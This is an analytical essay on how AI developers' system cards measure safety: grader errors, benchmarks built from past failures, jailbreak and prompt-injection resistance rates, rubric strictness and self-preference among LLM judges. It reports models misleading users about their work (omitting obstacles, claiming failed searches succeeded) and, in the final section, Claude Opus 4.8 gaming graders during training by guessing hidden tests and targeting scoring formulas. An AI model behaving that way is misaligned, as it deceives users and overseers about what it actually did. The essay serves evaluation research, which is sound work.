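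Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names the grader model, publishes its prompt or reports how often it agrees with human reviewers when describing these tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* also reports automated results for content safety, which Google distinguishes from human evaluation and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures.

### Test sets made from past failures

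OpenAI's main test set for Astra, Production Benchmarks, contains conversations representative of difficult cases from real use. Staff built it around cases where existing models did not yet give ideal answers, because recent models had scored near the maximum on the older tests. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so a score of 90% would not mean that one in ten ChatGPT answers breaks a policy.

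Testing on a collection of an older model's failures can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 100 of 1,000 difficult conversations, with only 10 failures in common. If staff keep only the 100 conversations where the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores 90%, even though the two are equally safe over the full thousand. The gap is likely to be smaller in practice, because related models share weaknesses and a model may answer the same prompt differently the second time.

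OpenAI acknowledges this effect in another test, which uses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Attacker models wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse on them than Astra. Astra might also have learned to resist only the attackers used in its training, so OpenAI sensibly took half the prompts from an attacker that had produced none of the training data.

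Another jailbreak test lets the attacker read the model's replies and change tactics over several turns. The model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all n attacks. If the attacks are independent and the model resists each one with probability r, it passes with probability rⁿ. For example, a model that resists 99% of single attacks would resist all of 100 attacks about 37% of the time.

The same arithmetic changes how large an improvement looks. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, OpenAI reports the average rate of resisting attacks per query, which rose by less than four points, from 96.23% to 99.79%. If queries were independent, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would have risen from 2% to 81%. Both ways of reporting are valid, but an average per query is better for measuring the risk from accidental exposure than from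 a persistent attacker.

Results can also lead staff to change the model before release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, says that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its two November models for high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. Thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated. Retesting on the same prompts would tend to make the fix look more effective than it is, so testing with a new attacker would give a fairer result.

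### Answers that mislead without breaking a content rule

An answer can contain nothing dangerous and still deceive the user about what the model did. OpenAI tested Astra separately for this kind of deception, in evaluations called Coding Deception and Broken Search Tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception".

A grader needs more than the final message to detect this sort of deception. Suppose a model writes that it searched for recent court rulings and found none, when every search returned an error. Nothing in the answer shows that the claim is false, so the grader needs the record of tool calls to catch it.

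Omissions are harder to judge because the rubric has to specify which obstacles a user needed to hear about. A model probably doesn't need to mention a failed download that worked on retry, but it should mention skipping half the tests because they wouldn't run. OpenAI found both GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and thezvi lists this among the highlights at the front of the card. A safe completion rate would probably not have shown this regression.

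### Publishing a change instead of a rate

In the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, Google DeepMind gives its automated safety scores as changes in percentage points. If violations fall by two points, a reader can't tell whether the rate went from 3% to 1% or from 30% to 28%. The company refers readers to its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for the evaluation approach and safety policies.

Developers have good reason to keep their test prompts confidential, because published prompts can end up in the training data of later models, and people looking for ways round the safeguards can study them. But readers then can't judge how hard the test is, and a model that passes 90% of very difficult requests may be safer than one that passes 99% of easy ones. A difference between two models on the same prompts is easier to interpret. OpenAI includes older models in its tables to show relative performance,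 and it advises against comparing scores across cards because its policies, graders and datasets change.

Grader error also affects a difference less than it affects a rate. If the grader catches a share s of failures and clears a share c of good answers, and the old and new models truly fail at rates p₁ and p₂, the difference between the measured rates is

m₂ − m₁ = (s + c − 1)(p₂ − p₁)

With s = 80% and c = 98%, a true fall from 2% to 1% appears as a fall from 3.56% to 2.78%. Both measured rates are much too high, but the difference of 0.78 points is fairly close to the true difference of 1 point. This holds only if s and c are the same for both models' answers.

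Proportional changes are less reliable. In the same example, the measured rate falls by only 22% when the true rate halves. One of OpenAI's headline results for Astra is a proportional change. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If some flags were false alarms that occurred equally often for both models, the real improvement was greater than OpenAI claimed.

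Keeping prompts confidential is a weak reason to withhold the rates, since OpenAI and Anthropic publish rates without printing their test sets. Readers can calculate the difference from two rates, but they can't work out either rate from the difference alone. Small losses can also build up unnoticed when each model is compared only with the last. If each of five successive models is 0.4 points worse than the one before, and every comparison has a margin of error of 0.5 points, the developer can truthfully call each decline insignificant while the failure rate rises by two points. Including the same older model in every table would expose the trend, as long as staff rerun it whenever the test changes.

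In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi accuses Google of comparing Argon, its newest model, with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others so that Argon always wins. Thezvi thinks the clearest case is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

Having two baselines to choose from makes a favourable result more likely, even without bad intent. If three models are equally safe and their measured scores differ only by chance, the new model has a one in two chance of beating a baseline picked in advance, but a two in three chance of beating at least one of the other two. Google may have had practical reasons for the switches, such as older results it could no longer reproduce. Reporting both comparisons for every measure would remove doubt about whether the choice of baseline favoured the new model.

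Google publishes much more than it used to. In 2025 Fortune reported that an AI governance expert had criticized the six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro for its "meager" information on safety evaluations. Google rejected the wider charge that it had broken its commitments on transparency. Argon has a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Thezvi welcomes the length but often can't tell what the scores mean. Google reports that Argon's red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which thezvi does not find very reassuring. To judge that claim, a reader would need to know the thresholds and how close the results came to them.

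### One model, two failure rates

Anthropic publishes two scores on single harmful requests for each model in general release. One is for the model without a system prompt, on the API that businesses and programmers use to build on it. The other is for the model on claude.ai, the consumer service, with that service's system prompt.

The table turns Anthropic's September scores into failure rates by subtracting each harmless response rate from 100%.

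| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | Not offered |

The system prompt cuts Fable 5.1's failures by more than 90% but Opus 5's by only 60%, which changes the ranking. Fable 5.1 scores worst of the five models through the API, but on claude.ai it practically ties with Fable 5 for the best score. If Anthropic had published only the claude.ai figures, readers would have seen no decline from Fable 5 and a clear improvement over Opus 5. A card that reported only relative changes could have given either impression, depending on whether staff had tested the API or claude.ai.

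The claude.ai rate is closer to what consumers get. The API rate describes the model before a business has added any instructions, and many businesses will write system prompts that cover their product but not drugs or violence. In the child safety part of the card, Anthropic encourages API developers to add safety instructions. Neither rate measures how often Claude causes harm in practice, which also depends on how many people make such requests and what they do with the answers.

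Longer conversations show the same pattern. On suicide and self-harm, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations without a system prompt and 94% on claude.ai. The 60% figure has a margin of error of 14 points, which would correspond to about 50 independent conversations. The improvement from Mythos 5's 54% is well within that margin, and Anthropic calls the two models comparable. With so few transcripts, people could easily read them all and publish how often they agreed with the grader.

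### Mythos 5.1's regression

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 both gave harmful answers 5.33% of the time on the API, compared with 3.66% for Opus 5 and 2.91% for Mythos 5. Their rate was about 1.8 times that of Mythos 5.

This difference is too large to be sampling noise. The published margin of error is 0.73 points for the new model and about 0.2 for Mythos 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also share one underlying model, and their scores without a system prompt differ by only 0.15 points, which is a rough sign that the test is stable. The new model's wider margin suggests that staff graded far fewer of its answers. If the answers are treated as independent, a 95% margin of 0.73 points corresponds to about 3,600 answers under the usual formula, compared with more than 50,000 for Opus 5.

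In explaining the regression, Anthropic compares the model with Opus 5, which makes the gap look smaller than a comparison with Mythos 5 would. But on the behavioral audit, comparing it with Opus 5 made the model look worse than comparing it with Mythos 5 would have. Opus 5 was Anthropic's previous release, so staff probably used it out of habit rather than choosing a baseline to suit each result. They also mentioned the weaker single-turn performance in the executive summary. An outside summary on LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, calls this everyday kind of safety a little worse on single requests but "basically fine".

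Most of the gap with Opus 5 comes from requests about illegal drugs, and less of it from disordered eating and targeted violence. The model often refused the explicit request but then gave closely related practical details. In one case it declined to give a dose for an injection but described how to make injecting safer. Many of the flagged answers actively discouraged drug use, and Anthropic calls its grading "deliberately conservative", which it chose to see a wider variety of possible failures.

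Mythos 5.1, the more permissive model, refused none of the benign prompts, but Mythos 5 had refused only 0.03%, so there was almost no room for improvement. The claude.ai system prompt offers a much better tradeoff, reducing harmful answers by nearly five percentage points while increasing unnecessary refusals by about a third of a point.

### Whether the model or the rubric is wrong

A strict rubric can misgrade answers. Services for people who use drugs give advice on safer injection because some of their clients will inject anyway. A rubric that fails any answer containing procedural detail would mark this advice as harmful, while a public-health worker might score it as good.

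Some scores on harmful requests slipped again with Anthropic's next model, Fable 5.2. Thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic let this happen, but suspects that the model is often right and the rubric wrong, and isn't worried because the rates remain high enough. A capable model may well draw finer distinctions than a rubric that staff wrote for its predecessors.

If the rubric graded Mythos 5 perfectly, about 45% of Mythos 5.1's flagged answers would have to be acceptable for the two models to have equal failure rates. If the rubric was too strict with both, the share would have to be higher. If half of each model's flagged answers were acceptable, the failure rates would be about 2.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 1.5% for Mythos 5, so the new model's rate would still be 1.8 times as high. A bad rubric explains a regression only if the new model gives more of the answers that the rubric misjudges. The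 concentration in illegal drugs makes this plausible, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the flagged answers its experts would have passed.

Experts sometimes disagree about what a good answer is. Anthropic's policy staff consider it an improvement that Mythos 5.1 less often suggests substitutes for self-harm, such as holding ice cubes. The company notes that these methods are clinically contested, so the same change might not have counted as an improvement under a rubric based on another clinical view.

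Staff can test a rubric fairly by giving specialists answers from both the old and new models, in random order and without the model names or the grader's verdicts. If the specialists conclude that the rubric is wrong, staff can correct it and regrade every model in the table. Publishing scores under the old and corrected rubrics for one release would show readers how much of the change came from the rubric. If staff relaxed the rubric only after seeing a bad score, and regraded only the new model, they could make a real regression look like an improvement.

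### What happens when staff check only the flagged answers

To save work, staff can deal with doubtful scores by reading only the answers that the grader flagged and throwing out the false alarms. This makes the score more accurate in some respects, but it can only lower the failure rate, because staff don't see the failures that the grader missed.

In the earlier example with a true failure rate of 1%, the grader flagged 278 of 10,000 answers, and 198 of the flags were false alarms. If reviewers make no mistakes, they remove all 198, and the reported rate drops from 2.78% to 0.8%. The 20 failures that the grader missed remain uncounted because nobody reviews them.

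The new figure is still much closer to the truth than the old one. When the true failure rate is higher, the same review can make the measured rate less accurate. At a true rate of 20%, removing the false alarms lowers the measured rate from 17.6%, which is already too low, to 16%. With perfect reviewers, the result is always s × p, so if the grader catches only half of the failures, the reported rate is half the true one. Any real failures that reviewers wrongly excuse lower it further.

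Comparisons between models are distorted even more when staff correct only one model's score. Suppose the old model also has a true failure rate of 1%, and staff leave its measured rate at 2.78% but correct the new model's to 0.8%. The new model then appears to fail 71% less often, although nothing has improved. Staff can also mislead readers without changing any numbers, by investigating only the scores that got worse. They will find false alarms behind many of these scores and can explain those declines away, while chance improvements go into the card unexamined.

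Anthropic avoided the more serious version of this problem. Its account of the drug answers makes the regression sound milder, but it left the 94.67% harmless response rate in the table. Its policy experts also read multi-turn transcripts, including some from areas where the model had done about as well as its predecessor.

To find the 20 missed failures, staff would have to search the 9,722 answers that the grader cleared. A random sample of 500 would contain about one failure on average, and more than a third of those samples would contain none. Staff would have to read nearly 5,000 answers to expect to find ten of the failures.

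A strict grader reduces the problem, which is a point in favour of Anthropic's conservative approach. A grader that catches 95% of failures and clears 95% of good answers would flag 590 of the 10,000 answers, about twice as many as before. Without review, its measured rate of 5.9% would be far too high. After a careful review of those 590 answers, the reported rate would be 0.95%, close to the true 1%. A lenient grader that caught 60% of failures would give reviewers much less to read, but even a perfect review would give a rate of 0.6%.

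## What happens to safety scores when the grader changes

A system card gives readers one grader's verdicts on one set of answers, so they can't see how much the score depends on the grader. Researchers can find out by saving the answers and grading them again with another model or another grader prompt. Since the answers are the same, any difference in scores comes from the grader, apart from the small variation between identical runs.

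### Rewording the policy

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether graders' verdicts stay the same when a safety policy is reworded without changing its meaning. They took 500 records of AI agents at work from two public collections and had graders call each one safe or unsafe under a written policy. Then they reworded the policy by rearranging its sentences, replacing terms with equivalents ("must not" with "is prohibited from"), or moving its exceptions into a section at the front. A rewording counted as equivalent only if three annotators agreed that it preserved the meaning in six respects, including the policy's scope and the level of risk it allows.

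Graders sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt is identical. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each original prompt three times and subtracted this background rate:

excess flips = flips after rewording − flips between identical runs

For comparison, they also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, which should change many verdicts. The first four graders in the table are small, cheap models of the kind companies use for bulk grading.

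| Grader | Flips between identical runs | Excess flips, all equivalent rewordings | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

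Weng and colleagues put the largest effect of a rewording that keeps the meaning at 9.1%, but their results include a 10.4% excess for Gemini 3 Flash when they rearranged the sentences. They also conclude that graders react to meaningless and meaningful changes "with comparable strength", but in their results meaningful changes had a much larger effect. Switching to a lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all of them from unsafe to safe.

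Changed verdicts don't always change the score. If 5% of verdicts flip, equally in both directions, the failure rate stays the same. But if four out of five of those flips go from unsafe to safe, the measured rate falls by three points, which would be a large error for a model that fails 5% of the time. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

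Unreadable verdicts raise a similar problem. In 153 cases, Gemini 3 Flash answered a reworded policy in a format the software couldn't parse. Counting these as flips would raise its excess from 7.6% to 26.6%. Any developer that grades automatically has to decide whether to drop such cases, rerun them or count them as failures.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model in the experiment, flipped no more often after rewording than between identical runs. Weng and colleagues still classify it as "fragile" and score it below GPT-5.4 mini, because 31% of its flips were on clear-cut cases. But its flips after rewording could all be ordinary noise. The result is encouraging for developers who grade with their largest models, though it comes from one model and 200 records.

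A grader that is steady under one policy may not be steady under another. GPT-5.4 mini had the smallest excess of the four small graders under the main policy and the largest under a second one. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) began with 37 models from an older generation and five types of grader prompt, and checked the verdicts against one person's labels on 534 examples. They similarly found that the best type of prompt depended on the model. A developer that replaces its grader with a newer model and keeps the old prompt may therefore change the error rates unintentionally.

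### When a rubric contradicts what the grader has learned

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 graders with definitions of safety that differed from the usual one. One definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, so even asking where to find resources on self-harm would fail. The main test set had 779 examples in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Human annotators had recorded the topic and severity of each example, which determined the correct verdict under any definition. The graders should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new definitions, but on average they changed about 5%.

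The graders' trouble did not come from misunderstanding the instructions. When Alloula and colleagues removed every mention of safety and asked for the same sorting into "class 1" and "class 2", the graders changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most of them also correctly applied an absurd rule that only ball sports are unsafe. The Claude models and one small model were among the exceptions, misjudging 15% to 45% of the material that was harmful by ordinary standards but had nothing to do with sport. When the ordinary definition applied, showing it to the graders made almost no difference to their accuracy.

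Weng and colleagues' lenient policy had a large effect, which seems to conflict with this result. But their policy only relaxed the standard for how serious a violation had to be, whereas Alloula and colleagues' definitions contradicted what most models learn in training. Weng and colleagues also counted how many verdicts changed without saying how many should have.

The clauses of a precise rubric that matter most to a developer are those that depart from the common view of safety, but a grader is most likely to ignore them. Anthropic's influence test, for example, counts partial help as harmful. A grader that has learned to accept cautious partial answers may keep accepting them, and the rubric would then describe a standard the grader didn't apply. If a new clause should raise the measured failure rate from 5% to 20%, but the grader changes only a third of the verdicts it needs to, the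 card will show 10%.

The same problem can occur when staff relax a rubric. If Anthropic decided its graders should accept advice on safer injection, a grader that had learned to treat drug instructions as harmful might keep failing responses that gave it. The score would still look bad, and staff could wrongly blame the model.

One advantage of grading with a developer's own model is that the developer has probably trained it on policies close to the rubric. A grader from another company may have learned different limits on what is acceptable. The advantage shrinks when the developer changes the rubric but keeps the same grader.

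Staff can check whether a rubric clause has an effect by grading the same transcripts with and without it. If the verdicts on the relevant cases hardly change, staff can try neutral labels or break the judgment into factual questions, such as whether the answer gives a dose. Rubrics can also supply facts that graders lack. When Alloula and colleagues explained slang and events too recent for the graders to know, the graders' accuracy improved on a separate English test set, and irrelevant explanations did little harm. The OpenAI and Anthropic graders in the study all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may follow unusual definitions better.

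### Six graders on the same answers

Changing the grader model can matter more than changing a few words in its prompt. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models grade the answers to 356 prompts. Three hundred prompts asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The other 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers in English, and Google Translate converted them into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. The graders answered six yes-or-no questions about each answer, including whether it was safe.

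On the English advice prompts, two graders gave the same safety verdict about 74% of the time on average. This sounds respectable, but when most verdicts are "safe", graders will often agree by luck. Vishnubhotla and colleagues correct for this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Two graders that each called 85% of answers safe at random would agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). For safety on the advice prompts, alpha was slightly below zero in all six languages. On the violence group, it ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French. The graders agreed much more on whether an answer to these prompts was a refusal, with alphas of about 0.9.

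Graders can produce an alpha near zero without guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other graders were far more lenient. Six graders form 15 pairs, and Haiku belongs to five of them. If Haiku had called 80% of the answers unsafe and the other five had called every answer safe, the pairs would still have agreed 73% of the time on average. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from one grader with a stricter view of what models should do. A developer that used Haiku would have reported a serious problem with answers that another grader might have rated almost entirely safe.

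Vishnubhotla and colleagues also rewrote the English advice answers in different styles while trying to keep the content the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety verdicts to only 78% of pairs of rewritten answers. It also detected what an answer contained more reliably than what it left out. In one case it rated the Hindi version of an answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but passed the English version, which also lacked them.

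The study has no human labels, so it can't establish which grader was right. On the advice prompts, the published agreement figures for French and Farsi are identical for all six questions, probably because of a copying error. Most of the graders are also well behind current models. The contrast between advice and violence is still plausible, because models learn to recognize violent requests from many examples, while companies differ on how much financial or medical advice a model should give.

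### When a model grades its own developer's answers

People have worried that models favour their own answers since at least 2024, when researchers found that language models could recognize their own writing and tended to prefer it. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested newer models' safety by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. An answer was safe if the model noticed the gap, asked about it or expressed suitable doubt, and unsafe if the model gave a definite answer as if nothing were missing. Four models answered, and each then graded all 200 answers.

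The table gives the share of answers that each grader marked as overconfident.

| Model that answered | Graded by GPT-5.5 | Graded by Claude Opus 4.8 | Graded by Grok 4.3 | Graded by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 22% | 33% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 28% | 44% | 28% |

GPT-5.5 came second when it graded itself, with 14% of its answers marked as overconfident. The other three graders marked an average of 30% as overconfident, which put it close to last. The doubling of its failure rate matters more than its rank, because with 50 answers per model, a single answer separates its 14% from Grok's 16%.

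GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient grader of the other three models' answers. It passed about 83% of them, compared with an average of 78% for the other graders. This leniency accounts for about 5 of the 16 points by which GPT-5.5 favoured itself. With so few answers, Afrasyab could not rule out that the remaining 11 points were due to chance.

Across all four models, he found that graders tended to favour answers from their own developer's model. There are only 24 ways to match four graders with four models, and the real matching produced the strongest effect of all 24. This gives a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04, which is the smallest this test can produce. He added the comparison of graders after reviewers commented on the work, so it needs repeating with more answers and more models from each developer.

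*aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) used a similar design with more data. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 3,000 messages to simulated users in mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations, and a model from each company graded all of them on a scale from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Google's messages an average of 4.14, compared with 3.16 from the other two graders. Keeman and Keeman describe the 0.99-point difference as a premium for the grader's own model family.

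Part of that figure comes from Gemini's tendency to give higher scores to every model. The published averages imply that it gave about 4.8 to the messages from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while the other graders gave them about 4.2. Subtracting this difference from the figure, as Afrasyab did for GPT-5.5, leaves roughly 0.4. The true figure could be even smaller, because the maximum score of 5 may hide some of Gemini's leniency towards the better messages.

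The other two graders, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded models from their own families about 0.12 points more harshly than the other graders did. Claude Opus 4.8 also showed no favouritism in Afrasyab's experiment. Same-family grading can therefore bias a score, but readers can't assume that it does, or that the bias always favours the developer.

### Names, familiar writing and shared blind spots

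A grader could favour models from its own family for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. One is information about who wrote the answer. Anthropic's September card includes a section on self-recognition bias. Staff can easily remove any leniency towards a named author by deleting names and other labels before grading. But a test that changes only the stated author can't detect whether the grader prefers a certain style or shares a mistake with the tested model.

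In experiments on ten frontier models, *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) showed that a model often rates the same action or piece of code more favourably when it appears in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. The effect was strongest for work the model had just produced, and weak or absent for work by people or other models. Telling the model that the work was its own made much less difference.

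In one coding experiment, models grading another model's code scored a random correct solution above a random faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when they graded code they had just written themselves. Some actions on a simulated computer got a risk rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the model rating them appeared to have taken them itself.

Familiar style can't fully explain the effect, because the same text got normal ratings in a new conversation. Grading each finished transcript in a new conversation therefore avoids most of the problem. Developers who grade saved transcripts probably do this already, so the risk is greater when a model reviews its own work during a task. A developer that tests its grader only on other models' work would miss the bias.

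Hiding the author doesn't help if the grader gives higher scores to writing that resembles its own, because it may still rate a familiar answer as clearer or more sensible. A grader from another developer is a better remedy, since it has learned a different style. Staff could also rewrite every answer in a neutral style before grading, but this might remove a harmful detail or add a warning that wasn't there.

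The grader and the tested model may also have learned the same mistake. If both wrongly treat a dose as safe, the grader will pass the answer without favouritism, and it would pass a competitor's answer with the same dose. But models from the grader's own family may make that mistake most often, so the effect on scores looks just like favouritism. Afrasyab tested only one model from each developer and can't separate these explanations.

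A grader from another developer can catch a shared mistake only if its own training didn't produce the same mistake. In Keeman and Keeman's study, the three graders agreed least about empathy, with an alpha of 0.24. The rubric limited the score for warm messages that only validate the user, but the graders tended to rate these messages too highly. Keeman and Keeman suspect that training on people's approval teaches models to please users and graders to mistake this for empathy. If every large developer trains its models this way, a panel of graders from all of them could share the mistake. Of the three remedies, only labeling by qualified people doesn't depend on how language models learn.

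### Mixed panels and human experts

A panel of graders works well when its members make different mistakes. If three independent graders are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict will be right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, no matter how many graders are added.

In the medical study, the graders mostly erred by passing answers that should have failed. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, a physician, labelled 50 of the answers without seeing which model wrote them or how the graders scored them. The stricter independent clinician accepted 52% of the answers and the more lenient one 70%, while the four graders accepted between 66% and 84%. GPT-5.5 passed 17 answers that the stricter clinician rejected and failed only one that this clinician accepted.

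The table shows how closely single graders and panels matched each clinician. It uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement between two raters, much as alpha does.

| Who must accept the answer | Agreement with stricter clinician | Agreement with more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.3 alone | 0.55 | 0.45 |
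| Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| At least two of the four | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| At least three of the four | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All four | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Majority of other developers' graders | 0.39 | 0.33 |

In this sample, no panel was clearly better than Grok 4.3 alone. The margins of error are wide and overlap heavily, so the table doesn't show that Grok is the best grader or that panels never help. The stricter clinician still rejected about a quarter of the answers that all four graders accepted.

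Excluding graders from a model's own developer still removed the advantage GPT-5.5 gained from grading itself. The full panel's ranking also stayed the same whichever grader Afrasyab dropped. A mixed panel can therefore make comparisons between developers fairer while still understating every developer's failure rate.

Safety scores also depend on how a panel of graders combines its verdicts. Keeman and Keeman report that, on messages that called for crisis handling, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 9.7% as failures and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 30.8%. If two graders give a message 2 out of 5 and a third gives it 5, the average is 3 but the median is 2. When a score below 3 counts as a failure, the message passes on the average and fails on the median. Using the median reduces the effect of a single lenient grader, though it doesn't help when most of the panel is lenient.

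A stricter rule accepts an answer only if every grader does. In the medical sample, GPT-5.5 alone accepted 17 answers that the stricter clinician rejected, and rejected one that this clinician accepted. Under the stricter rule, those numbers were 8 and three. Measured against the more lenient clinician, the rule wrongly rejected nine answers. Which rule is better therefore depends partly on which clinician's judgment is treated as correct.

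Human labels have problems too. The two independent clinicians gave the same label to only 74% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.47. Some of the questions were also poor. The 50 answers came from 33 shortened prompts. Afrasyab found that 14 of these prompts were still answerable after the cut and that seven were administrative or rewriting tasks, where medical caution wasn't the right standard. A developer that uses experts should have at least two label the same answers independently and publish how often they agree. It should also let them mark a question as unsuitable, so that models aren't penalized for bad questions.

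### How far these results apply to developers' private graders

None of these experiments tested a private grader with the prompt its developer uses. Many of the graders were small or old, and developers may have tuned their private prompts more. The experiments show that errors of this size are possible, but readers can't use them to correct the scores in a system card.

Like other grader errors, leniency towards models from the grader's own family largely cancels out when a developer compares its own models with one another, as in the behavioral audit. It still distorts absolute failure rates, comparisons with other companies' models, and comparisons in which one model writes more like the grader than the other does. For example, a grader that is most lenient towards its own transcripts could make its successor look worse by comparison.

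Using other developers' graders isn't always practical. When Afrasyab tried to grade the uncut conversations with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's moderation system rejected every request, so he used an older OpenAI model for those. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop three OpenAI models because content filters blocked their test material. Transcripts about weapons would probably trigger more blocks unless the developers arranged exemptions for each other. A company may also not want to send an unreleased model's output to a competitor.

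A grader that runs on the developer's own computers avoids both problems. Keeman and Keeman built one for mental-health conversations by training Google's open model Gemma to imitate scores that they had corrected using one psychologist's ratings. They report that it catches 92% of crises, measured against those corrected scores, and that it got slightly worse at judging advice and boundaries. It may keep some of the blind spots that Google's training produced, although they present independence from AI companies as its main strength.

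Developers can measure most of these effects on transcripts they already have, and only they can do so for their private tests. Without running the tested model again, they can reword the rubric, hide the author's identity from the grader, bring in an outside grader and compare the verdicts with expert labels. The main rewording experiment by Weng and colleagues took eight grading calls per record for each grader. At that rate, checking all 160 conversations in Anthropic's influence test would take 1,280 calls per grader.

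## Claude models that screen training records, repair tests and review the draft report

Before a release, Anthropic's models grade finished answers. They also read the records of a new model's training, monitor how early versions behave in the company's own work, help fix the software that runs the tests, and check a draft of the system card. A mistake in these other tasks can be harder to notice than a wrong score, because it affects which problems people at the company hear about.

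### Screening the training records

Much of a model's later training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt, called an episode, leaves a transcript. Staff search these transcripts for surprises and for reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task as intended.

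Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across the training of Claude Opus 4.8, whose system card is dated May 28, 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 summarized them recursively, which usually means summarizing a long text in pieces and then summarizing the summaries. It also rated how surprising or concerning the behaviour in each summary was. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

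A screen like this can find problems that nobody had thought to list, but summarizing a very long transcript can drop a single suspicious sentence. If each of three rounds of summarizing has a 90% chance of keeping that sentence, it reaches the final summary only 73% of the time. Staff could estimate the loss by planting known misconduct in some transcripts and counting how often it appears in the final summary.

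The screen showed that Opus 4.8 mentioned graders, checkers and hidden tests more than earlier models had, though Anthropic describes that comparison as anecdotal. In roughly 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Sometimes it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. In other episodes it worked out the scoring formula from a stated baseline score and targeted that formula, or gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

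Anthropic calls this the most concerning trend in the training of Opus 4.8, because it may mean that the model prioritises looking successful over succeeding. Anthropic found no matching rise in bad behaviour and expected no significant new problems in the released model.

### Counting grader awareness

By September, Anthropic was measuring grader awareness throughout training. Grader awareness is a model's reasoning about how its work will be scored. For Mythos 5.1, the measure was the yes-or-no count by Opus 4.8 described earlier, which excludes cases where the prompt mentions grading. A model that brings up a grader unprompted has probably learned to expect one.

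Staff still had to decide whether to count the excluded transcripts as "not aware" or leave them out of the calculation. Suppose 400 of 1,000 transcripts are excluded because their prompts mention a grader, and the rater finds awareness in 300 of the other 600. The rate is 30% under the first method and 50% under the second. Anthropic charted the rates using the first method, then recalculated them using the second. The ranking of the four groups of episodes it was comparing stayed the same, and awareness still changed little during training.

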